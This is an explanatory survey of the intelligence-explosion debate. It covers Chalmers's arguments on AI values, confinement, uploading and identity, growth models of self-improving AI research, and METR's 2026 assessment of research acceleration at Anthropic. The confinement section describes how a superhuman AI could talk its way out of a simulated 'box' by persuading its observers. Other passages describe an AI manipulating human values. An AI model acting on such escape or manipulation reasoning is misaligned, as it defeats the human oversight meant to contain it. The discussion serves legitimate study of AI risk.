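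Harder discoveries don't necessarily mean slower progress either, because the amount of research can also grow. The supply of human scientists grows slowly, but a company with one good AI researcher could run thousands of copies, and their discoveries would let it run more copies or better ones. If research effort grows faster than the difficulty of the next discovery, progress accelerates even though each discovery is harder than the last. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, argue that evidence from machine learning makes growth this fast plausible. A commenter on their draft objected that identical copies of an AI are worth less than different researchers with their own ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini replied that ordinary hiring also has diminishing returns, since a company that keeps hiring from a fixed pool of talent has to take weaker candidates. The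 commenter accepted that a few copies of a talented researcher would help, but answered that a company staffed entirely by them would be a "groupthink factory" because they would all share the same blind spots.

The gains in chess and Go are linear in players' ratings but exponential in their odds of winning, because the ratings are roughly logarithmic. In chess, every 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten. Chalmers had already noticed that the argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another. Neither ratings nor odds measure how much better a system has become at designing AI, which is what the proportionality thesis is about. Steady gains can also take a system quickly through the range that matters to people, as they did in mathematics between 2023 and 2026.

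The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If people still have to do a tenth of the work of AI research at their own pace, AI cannot make the whole more than ten times faster, however clever it gets. But a tenfold speedup would still mean a decade of progress in a year. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one, and nearly as worrying. According to the abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but self-improvement could credibly change what AI can do in a short time, in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad's critique doesn't rule out that possibility, but it does remove any reason to treat the mouse comparison as a forecast.

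### Conditions for a good outcome

Chalmers assumed that an intelligence explosion could go well or badly, and he asked what its makers could do to improve the odds of a good outcome. They could constrain the machine's values or its contact with the world.

The simplest way to get a machine with human values is to make an upload. Human values are imperfect, but people understand the imperfections. Someone who builds an AI from scratch has to supply the values, and each obvious way of doing this can go wrong. An AI that wants to satisfy human values might do so by changing what people value. An AI that values the same things as people might compete with them for those things. An AI doesn't have to be hostile to cause a disaster. If it cares about scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, Chalmers would not expect people to survive in the long run. Developers of systems that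 learn also can't write the values in directly, so they can only reward behaviour they approve of and hope that the right values result.

The values then have to survive every later generation. An AI might face a crisis that it can solve only by building a powerful successor, with no time to get the successor's values right. Chalmers suggested that the first systems should strongly dislike creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next. He admitted that competition would push developers to ignore such limits.

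Chalmers doubts two shortcuts that would make the problem easier. If Immanuel Kant was right that a fully rational being is also fully moral, and if intelligence goes with rationality, a far more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Chalmers leans towards David Hume's view that a mind can have any goals, however rational it is. Robin Hanson has proposed that AI systems should obey the law, which he considers more important than sharing our values. Chalmers replies that a much more powerful AI with different values would have little incentive to obey our laws, and that its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants.

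Chalmers proposed limiting a machine's contact with the world by building it inside a simulated one and watching how it behaves before letting it out. He called the ideal version a "leakproof singularity" and showed that it is impossible, because a simulation is useful only if people observe it, and whatever they observe can influence them. A far superhuman AI could describe the diseases it would cure and the people who will die while its makers hesitate, or it could find something more persuasive. To prevent this, its makers would have to stop information getting in as well as out, because even a collection of human texts would teach it a great deal about human psychology. If the simulated world turned out badly, switching it off might also be unacceptable, because Chalmers thinks this would be a form of genocide if its inhabitants were conscious. He would slow the simulation down instead.

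Chalmers still recommended confining early systems, where confinement is more likely to work. Developers have done nearly the opposite, training their leading models on an enormous amount of human writing and letting the public talk to them. This removes much of the protection that isolation could have given, so a good outcome depends more on the systems' values.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested another form of protection, an "AI Nanny" that would prevent anyone from building more advanced AI until people understood the risks better. Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration but doubted that a nanny could be built in time. It is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same ability, so somebody would probably build a more capable system without the safeguards first.

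### Four futures for people

If AI passes human level, Chalmers sees four possible futures for people: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. In isolation, people and machines would have little to do with each other, perhaps because one group lived in a virtual world. He thinks many people would find it unattractive to cut themselves off from all later progress. Isolation would also last only as long as the machines left people alone.

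In the future Chalmers calls inferiority, people share a world with far more capable machines, as the unaltered people do in Vinge's best case. Chalmers doubts that this would be workable, because the machines would think so much faster, and he fears that it would greatly diminish the significance of human lives. He grants that it would be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else. Whether this future could count as positive depends on how much say people kept. A person can live well and make real decisions alongside someone much cleverer, but only if the cleverer one reliably respects those decisions.

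Chalmers prefers integration, in which people become superhuman themselves. They could start by enhancing their brains, as Kurzweil expects. But living tissue is slow, so Chalmers thinks people who want to keep up with machines will probably have to replace it entirely by uploading. Uploading makes people better off only if the upload is conscious and the person who chose it survives as the upload.

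### Would an upload be conscious?

Nobody knows how brains produce consciousness. Philosophers such as John Searle and Ned Block are sympathetic to biological theories, which hold that only living things can be conscious. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system's parts are organised, whatever they are made of. Chalmers sides with the functionalists on this point and supports their view with a thought experiment about gradual replacement.

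Suppose surgeons replace one neuron in a woman's brain with a tiny device that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so her behaviour doesn't change. The surgeons then replace the rest of her neurons one at a time. At every stage she says and does what she would have anyway, so if she said she was conscious before the surgery, she still says so afterwards.

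As her neurons are replaced, her experience could vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay the same. If it vanished at one particular replacement, a single neuron, or some part of one, would make the difference between a full inner life and none, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely. If it faded, she might see only in black and white or no longer experience sound by the halfway point. Yet she would still describe bright colours and presumably believe what she said, so she would be conscious and badly wrong about her own experience. Chalmers thinks it is by far the most plausible that her experience stays the same. If he is right, any system with the same organisation as a conscious brain is also conscious. A simulated mind would then really be conscious, just as a simulated computer really is a computer, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet.

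The argument assumes that such a device is possible. If neurons do something that no computer can reproduce, the replacement fails at the first step. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objected that neurons constantly adapt to new situations. Chalmers replied that the model would then have to include the mechanisms of adaptation. This makes the model bigger, though not impossible in principle.

A more serious problem, as Chalmers conceded in 2012, is that fading experience would be strange but not contradictory. The woman's report cannot settle the question, because the devices guarantee that she will say she feels fine. A defender of the biological view can reply that she has lost part of her experience and the ability to notice the loss. Chalmers's best answer is that we have no more idea how neurons produce consciousness than how silicon could, so there is no good reason to favour neurons.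 That makes it reasonable to think uploads could be conscious, but doesn't prove it.

Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that uploads are conscious. He is probably right about how people would react, which is a reason to settle the question beforehand. If the biological theorists are correct and everyone had uploaded, the uploads would report that they were flourishing but feel nothing, and nobody would be left who could discover the mistake.

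### Would it be you?

A conscious upload might still be a different person from the original. A twin who matched you molecule for molecule would have the same organisation and the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed you, the twin's survival wouldn't save you. So even if consciousness depends only on organisation, personal identity depends on something more.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a person to survive. On psychological theories, a person survives through continuing memories and other connected mental states, and on biological theories, through a continuing brain or body. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 17% towards a biological one. The survey included a question about a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter, but none about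 uploading. Of those philosophers, 38% considered the duplication survival and 31% considered it death.

The case against surviving an upload begins with one that leaves the original brain intact. Chalmers uses himself as the example: Dave walks out of the laboratory, and a digital Dave wakes up in the computer. Most people would say that the biological Dave is still Dave, with a right to his house and his friends, and that the digital one is a copy. Now suppose the same procedure destroys the brain. The digital Dave is the same as in the first case, so if he wasn't Dave then, it is hard to see how destroying the original brain could make him Dave.

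One answer is that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely, so the digital Dave counts as Dave once he has no rival. A person's survival would then depend on what happens to somebody else, which many people find hard to accept. Chalmers prefers to say that Dave's life splits in two and that he survives as both. The law would then have to decide which of them owns his property.

The argument that a person survives uploading also relies on gradual replacement. Surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months, and he remains conscious throughout. After the first month he is surely still Dave. Each later month changes no more than the first did, so the upload that exists after 100 months is still Dave. Anyone who denies this has to say that at some point replacing 1% of his brain kills him. If the steps are smaller, they have to say that replacing a single neuron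 could kill him, even though people lose neurons all the time.

Many small steps can add up to a large change, so a critic could say that Dave survives a little less each month until he is gone. But the matter in an ordinary brain also changes over the years, so the same reasoning suggests that we are all slowly dying in this way. Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival.

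Chalmers then speeds up the process. If Dave survives replacement over 100 months, he should survive it over hours, minutes or seconds, and it is hard to see why he would die if everything happened at once. The critics have a better reply here. In the gradual case each new part joins a working brain, whereas in the instant case nothing connects the old system with the new one. Similarly, a ship replaced plank by plank over the years is plausibly still the same ship, but a replica built from scratch is not. The philosopher Barry Dainton also distinguishes the two cases, because he thinks survival requires a continuous stream of consciousness, or at least the potential for one. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubt that people could survive either procedure. They argue, for example, that an object cannot move from one place to another without passing through the places in between. Chalmers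 answers that a university can do so by decree, but people may differ from universities in this respect.

Chalmers also considers the possibility that memory, bodily continuity and continuous consciousness are all there is, and that no further fact determines whether the person who wakes up tomorrow is really you. Destructive uploading would then be nearly as good as an ordinary night's sleep, mainly because sleep would preserve less than we thought. By 2012 he was more sympathetic to this view than to the view that a further fact exists, though he admitted that he could not stop caring about his own future in the usual way.

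Many people expect destructive uploading to come first. Technicians would freeze a brain, scan it slice by slice and build a model from the scans. Gradual uploading would need something like tiny robots that learn how each neuron behaves and then replace it. The method that could be available first is therefore the one whose benefit is most in doubt, and Chalmers says he would hesitate before undergoing it himself.

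Some people already face a form of this choice, because companies offer to freeze their customers' brains in the hope that someone will later revive or upload them. Thorstad points out that the decision depends on timing as well as philosophy, since the longer a singularity takes, the more likely it is that the preservation fails or the company goes out of business. Freezing a living person's brain is also fatal. If no brain is preserved, Chalmers imagines that a superhuman AI might reconstruct the person from their writings, recordings and medical data.

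## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

Chalmers's argument depends on whether each generation of AI can improve the next by as much as the previous generation improved it. Economists and computer scientists have written equations for this process, and researchers can now estimate some of the quantities in them from data. The equations make it clearer what an intelligence explosion would require and how long it would take, but they don't establish whether one will happen.

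### From slowing growth to infinity

Suppose AI does all the research that produces better AI. Let A be the capability of the best system, and let it grow at a rate proportional to a power r of its present level:

dA/dt = kA^r

The constant k sets the overall pace. To double, capability must grow by A, and it grows at a speed proportional to A^r, so the doubling time is proportional to A^(1−r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

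If r is below 1, the doublings get longer. With r = 0.5, each takes 41% longer than the last, and in the long run capability grows only as the square of time. If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter by a constant factor, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. With r = 2, each takes half as long as the last, and capability reaches infinity in twice the time the first doubling took.

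The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the equation for exponents between 1 and 2, and was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce infinity. Any exponent above 1 is enough, but the date depends on its size. If the starting rate, held constant, would double capability in a year, capability becomes infinite after one year with an exponent of 2, ten years with 1.1 and a hundred years with 1.01. Reaching infinity within fifty years requires an exponent of at least 1.02.

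Nobody in this field seems to expect capability to become literally infinite. If a model gives an infinite value at some date, its equation must have stopped describing the world by then. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors published one such curve for world population, which reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 (Li, Gao and colleagues, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, 2026). That day has passed, but the curve had described a long stretch of history well, and a model of AI could also be useful for a while before it fails.

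Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. Kurzweil preferred an equation in which capability, A, grows at a rate proportional to A × log(A), because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. The number of digits in A then doubles at regular intervals, but A always remains finite.

### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent r combines two effects that economists have studied in ordinary research. Charles Jones published the usual equation in 1995:

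dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up as researchers are added. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory that doubles its staff makes progress only 41% faster, because people repeat each other's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

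If the number of human researchers stays fixed, the exponent on A is only 1 − β, so growth slows down. That changes once AI systems do the research, because better software then supplies more researchers. If A measures how efficiently AI uses computing power, a company with a fixed amount of computing power C has a workforce of L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

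The exponent r is now 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. Growth accelerates if the extra researchers speed up research more than the harder ideas slow it down.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord of Oxford University points out that this model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, since the systems become cheaper to run but no cleverer. Developers could also work on making them cleverer, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound.

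Researchers usually report λ/β, the return on research effort, which is above 1 exactly when r is. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concluded in 2025 that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli lists Eth and Davidson's estimate of the return as 1 to 4, along with estimates of 1.89 for language models, about 1.2 for computer vision and 0.83 for computer chess. Most of these estimates are above 1, but their ranges usually extend below it.

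In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated how fast AI progress could accelerate. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They averaged estimates from three areas of AI research and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Better software currently doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months, and with these values each further doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today, so a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

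This calculation assumes that nothing else slows progress, and its inputs are weak. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas duplicated work would make the gain less than double. If λ is 1 and the ratio of λ to β stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. The estimates also come from years in which companies were using increasing amounts of computing power, so some of the progress credited to better ideas may have come from better hardware. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the return look too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which could make the return look too low.

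Another reason for caution is how much AI could enlarge the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computers to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's systems. Leading companies now employ thousands. Economists have tested these equations mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, so nobody knows whether they would hold after such a jump.

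### Why infinity needs ever shorter generations

Ord recounts that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff worked through the case r = 2 in 1985. The doublings take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years in total. Yudkowsky described the same schedule in 1996 for computers that design faster computers.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) started from knowledge instead, assuming that each equal addition to the world's knowledge W multiplies computer speed V by a constant factor, so V = e^W. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their own speed, then dW/dt = V, and V = 1/(1 − t) when the starting speed is 1. Speed then becomes infinite at t = 1, even though knowledge grows far more slowly than speed.

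If no doubling can take less than three months, Solomonoff's schedule is unchanged for the first three years and nine months, by which time computers are 16 times as fast as at the start. The next doubling takes three months instead of six weeks, so at year four they are 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast. From then on, growth is ordinary exponential growth. Speed increases 16-fold every year, reaching 512 times the starting level at year five.

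Ord proved a theorem that covers every case of this kind. He treats progress as a series of separate rounds, each with its own generation time and gain. Capability reaches infinity by some date if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum. Infinitely many rounds must fit in before that date, because a finite number of rounds, each with a finite gain, can only produce a finite result.

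For capability to become infinite in a finite time, the generation time has to approach zero fast enough. If the rounds last 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so capability never becomes infinite, even if each round brings a vastly larger gain than the last. If the rounds last 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year, 1/8 year and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years, and capability becomes infinite within that time even if each round adds only the same small amount.

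The equation dA/dt = kA^r treats improvement as continuous, with no delay between inventing a better system and putting it to work. Li and colleagues found that adding any fixed delay to a model of this kind prevents A from becoming infinite in finite time, whatever the return on research. With Chan and colleagues' values and a delay of three months, the number of digits in A eventually doubles about every six months. That is still far faster than exponential growth, so the delay alone does not make progress manageable.

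Generation times are very unlikely to shrink to zero in practice. Replacing today's chip-making machines could take decades, and training a leading model can take three months or more. An AI system can rewrite some of the software around it in seconds, but that improves only a small part of what makes it good at research. Ord therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. Growth would start at the exponential rate that people can achieve and speed up while AI shortened the generation time. Once the generation time could get no shorter, growth would settle at a faster exponential rate, then level off as the systems approached some limit.

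Ord doesn't find this especially reassuring, since even a constant tenfold speedup of research would bring many of the same dangers.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Models with a single measure of AI labour assume that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible for AI research. He doubts that any number of first-year computer science students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

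His model therefore separates capability from efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, but people still have to do the rest at their own pace. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. An explosion with fixed hardware and a fixed human staff requires both to improve fast enough, and rapid progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

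Tadepalli calculated one return for efficiency and one for capability. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability return is the number of times the same increase in effort doubles the limit set on research output by tasks that only humans can do. Both returns have to be above 1.

To estimate the efficiency return, Tadepalli divided the growth rate of AI's efficiency, 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86. This gives 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he used measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests how long a task AI can complete half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. The length AI can handle has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software. He estimates that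 each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. His estimate of the capability return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. Only the capability return was above 1 in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. His finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is firmer, because the efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

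The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving, and researchers' estimates of this differ by more than a factor of ten. One of the four estimates that Tadepalli combined, based on the falling cost of running models, is 1.17 a year. Another is 0.09, because it counts only improvements that work at any scale, not those that help more as training runs get larger. Used alone, these figures would give efficiency returns of about 1.4 and 0.1. The lower figure may be closer to what developers could achieve if their computing power stopped growing, which is the situation in a software intelligence explosion.

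In this model, a government could prevent an explosion by slowing efficiency improvements alone. At Tadepalli's central estimate, a 6% cut in the efficiency return would be enough. But at the top of his interval the cut would have to be 60%, and nobody can tell in advance how large a cut is needed. Efficiency improvements also make AI cheaper for users, so companies would have strong reasons to resist a limit.

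### Whether computing power limits research

Tadepalli counts the computing power needed to run AI researchers but not what they would need for experiments. A company with a million AI researchers might have plenty of ideas but be unable to test most of them. But good researchers can learn more from each experiment by choosing it carefully or running a small version first.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can replace computing power. Using 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they looked at how much more computing power per employee the companies used as it became cheaper relative to wages. This gave them an estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers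 can largely make up for missing computing power. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power limits research however many researchers there are, and at 0 extra researchers achieve nothing without more computing power.

With an elasticity below 1, a software-only explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as AI improves, and so quickly that human researchers could set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. With an elasticity above 1, an explosion is possible if the return on research is high enough.

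The two estimates of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and staff are 2.58 and −0.10. The first treats computing power as a single quantity. Its price fell sharply relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, so it looks like a good substitute for staff. The second counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The companies kept paying for the experiments, which suggests that staff couldn't replace them. An elasticity below zero makes no sense in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

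Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on computing power for research, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they admit that it could make the −0.10 badly wrong. When they calculated the price of computing power differently, the 2.58 fell to 0.89, which is below the threshold. That change would make an explosion very unlikely instead of possible, although they describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check.

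The disagreement is about whether small experiments show what will work in large models. If they do, AI researchers could test many ideas with little computing power and run a large experiment only for the best. Chan and colleagues note that developers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and might learn to do it better, but that small tests may reveal little about what works at the largest scale. Companies could learn more by giving research teams different amounts of computing power and comparing their progress.

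### What people could predict during an explosion

The equations so far give a single date at which capability becomes infinite. Li and colleagues made the timing random. In their model, useful ideas arrive at unpredictable moments, each multiplies capability, and a more capable system finds the next one sooner on average. An explosion still requires a return on research above 1, but the randomness greatly affects its date. Their results use Chan and colleagues' values and are meant as an illustration, not a forecast.

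| Improvement from each idea | Average time to infinity | Range in 90% of cases | Average time left when an observer can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | 10 months |
| Twofold | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | About 8 days |

The last column assumes an observer who must distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth with at most a 5% chance of error. The observer can do this with most of the time still left if progress consists of many small ideas, but only very late if it consists of a few breakthroughs. In the twofold case, progress is by then about ten times as fast as at the start. Li and colleagues made the task unrealistically easy, because their observer sees every idea as it arrives and knows both the initial pace and exactly how much an explosion would increase it.

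As the date gets closer, the uncertainty about it shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining. With twofold ideas, the standard deviation of the remaining time is always 37% of its average, even for someone who knows every parameter of the model. When ten months remain on average, the standard deviation is nearly four months, and when one month remains, it is about eleven days.

A government that needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time would have to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. But the doubling time in this example starts at 4.5 months, so the government would have to begin before that point, when no one yet knew whether an explosion was coming.

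Because the return on research is uncertain, an explosion could come much later than the median estimate. Li and colleagues took one published range for the return and kept only the values above 1, which lead to an explosion. Half of these explosions took more than 17 months, 15% more than five years and 7% more than ten. Even an explosion that is certain to happen could therefore look like steady growth for years.

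Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out growth towards infinity. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but capability would still be finite on every date. Many people would nevertheless take those three months as a sign of growth towards infinity. Even a measure that does go to infinity may be harmless. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes on a particular kind of task, but that doesn't make it superhuman at anything else. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, which are easier to measure than intelligence and matter more for how an explosion would develop.

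### How soft the takeoff would be

The same equations can produce a hard or a soft takeoff. The table below assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and shows how long software efficiency takes to grow a thousandfold, and then a thousandfold again. The return of 0.83 is the estimate from computer chess, with β set to 1.

| Return on research | First thousandfold gain | Next thousandfold gain |
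|---|---|---|
| 1.39, with no minimum doubling time | 18 months | 5 weeks |
| 1.39, with at least three months per doubling | 32 months | 30 months |
| Exactly 1 | 45 months | 45 months |
| 0.83 | 6.7 years | 22 years |

Only the first row becomes a hard takeoff, and only if doublings eventually take days and then hours. Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate would also favour a soft takeoff, because progress would then depend on how fast companies could build data centres. An efficiency return below 1, which Tadepalli found in 44% of his simulations, would favour a soft takeoff too. Efficiency can't improve forever, and Davidson and Houlden include a limit in their model. If the limit is about a thousand times today's level, the second thousandfold gain never happens.

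The minimum generation time is the best support for a soft takeoff, because it depends on how long training and experiments physically take, while the returns on research are very uncertain. But this minimum slows progress only if each generation brings a modest gain. If every three-month generation were ten times as efficient as the last, a thousandfold gain would take nine months. Chan and colleagues also point out that developers can keep improving a model after its main training run, which could make the effective generation time much shorter than three months.

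Even the second row would be a very fast soft takeoff. The change would take less than three years, and most institutions would find it hard to follow. The wider economy would probably change more slowly, because factories and medical trials can't speed up as easily as software.

Whether people could use the extra time depends partly on research into overseeing AI. Li and colleagues modelled a company that assigns a fixed share of its AI workforce to oversight and the rest to making AI more capable. Except in a borderline case, the size of the share affects the timing but not whether oversight keeps up in the long run. Whether it keeps up depends on how much each field benefits from extra researchers and how quickly its problems get harder. A company could instead increase the share as its AI improves. With Chan and colleagues' values, an explosion would become steady exponential growth if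 the company assigned 47% of the workforce to work other than making AI more capable when AI is ten times as capable as today, and 85% when it is a thousand times as capable. Even then, oversight could keep falling further behind if its problems get harder too quickly.

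## The 2026 measurement of faster AI research at Anthropic

Every model of self-improving AI depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and until recently people outside the leading companies could only guess at this. On 5 November 2026 METR, the nonprofit whose measurements of task length Tadepalli used, published the most direct estimate so far, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup.

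### What METR examined

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes their list of what the company let them see. The list included test scores for models the public has never used, measurements of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, staff numbers, code output, and documents about research AI had done by itself. METR's staff also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

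METR compared Anthropic's current pace of research with its earlier pace, because it had no control group of Anthropic researchers working without AI. It could measure the change fairly directly, but it had to infer the cause.

Progress here means gains on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, cites a rule of thumb from Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index. Under this rule, a five-point gain corresponds to roughly a doubling in the length of the software tasks a model can complete. If the rule also holds for AECI, a steady rise in the score means exponential growth in task length, and a steeper rise means a shorter doubling time. At 1.9 times the pace, a doubling time of four months would fall to about nine weeks.

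### Nearly twice the earlier pace

METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier rate, the past year's progress would have taken about two years. METR also considered other evidence and judges overall that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

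Part of the acceleration is visible only in Anthropic's unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three whose training finished between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR got a higher figure than Anthropic's previously published estimate of 1.7 because METR included the newest models. People who follow only public releases will therefore tend to notice a change of pace late.

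METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more computing power every year, but it was already doing so before October 2025. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's warning that this number is uncertain. If Anthropic now moves at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would supply about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the company would move at about 1.2 times its old pace.

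Some of the reasoning behind the 80% is public. Luisa Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted so long. The timing also fits, since the acceleration began around when Anthropic's model Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But METR also thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If so, the timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because those causes partly explain what happened in October 2025.

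AI still works mostly as an assistant. One Anthropic researcher said that promising directions had emerged because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". By Anthropic's own count, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish by August, under human supervision, up from almost none at the start of the year. However, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training.

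METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration over the next twelve months, such as a shortage of data, of new ideas for algorithms, or of computing power for training and experiments. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck. This is directly relevant to whether a lack of computing power for experiments would hold AI researchers back, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and it says it is not confident in its current view.

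### Why staff estimates are so much higher

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than METR measured. According to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the median researcher said in February 2026 that the model Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, and the average reported gain from its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, was fourfold. By October, users of the most capable internal model reported an average gain of about twelvefold.

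These numbers are hard to believe if taken literally. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, explains that with a fourfold gain, Anthropic would be equally willing to keep its AI or trade it for employees who worked four times as fast, in meetings as well as in coding. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that point.

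People may misjudge how much AI helps them, as software engineers did in an earlier METR study. They may also be reporting something other than useful output. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median estimates were that AI made participants three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Researchers who can test ideas faster will also test some that are less worthwhile. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier finding.

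METR treated the October figures as very weak evidence. Staff gave them with little thought in informal Slack polls, and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. METR's November findings suggest that this was a good objection.

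### What outsiders can and cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

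Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. The concern about speeding up other companies is serious, but it will apply to every future measurement of this kind, and more strongly as AI research gets faster. Regulators could see the full evidence in confidence without revealing these methods to competitors.

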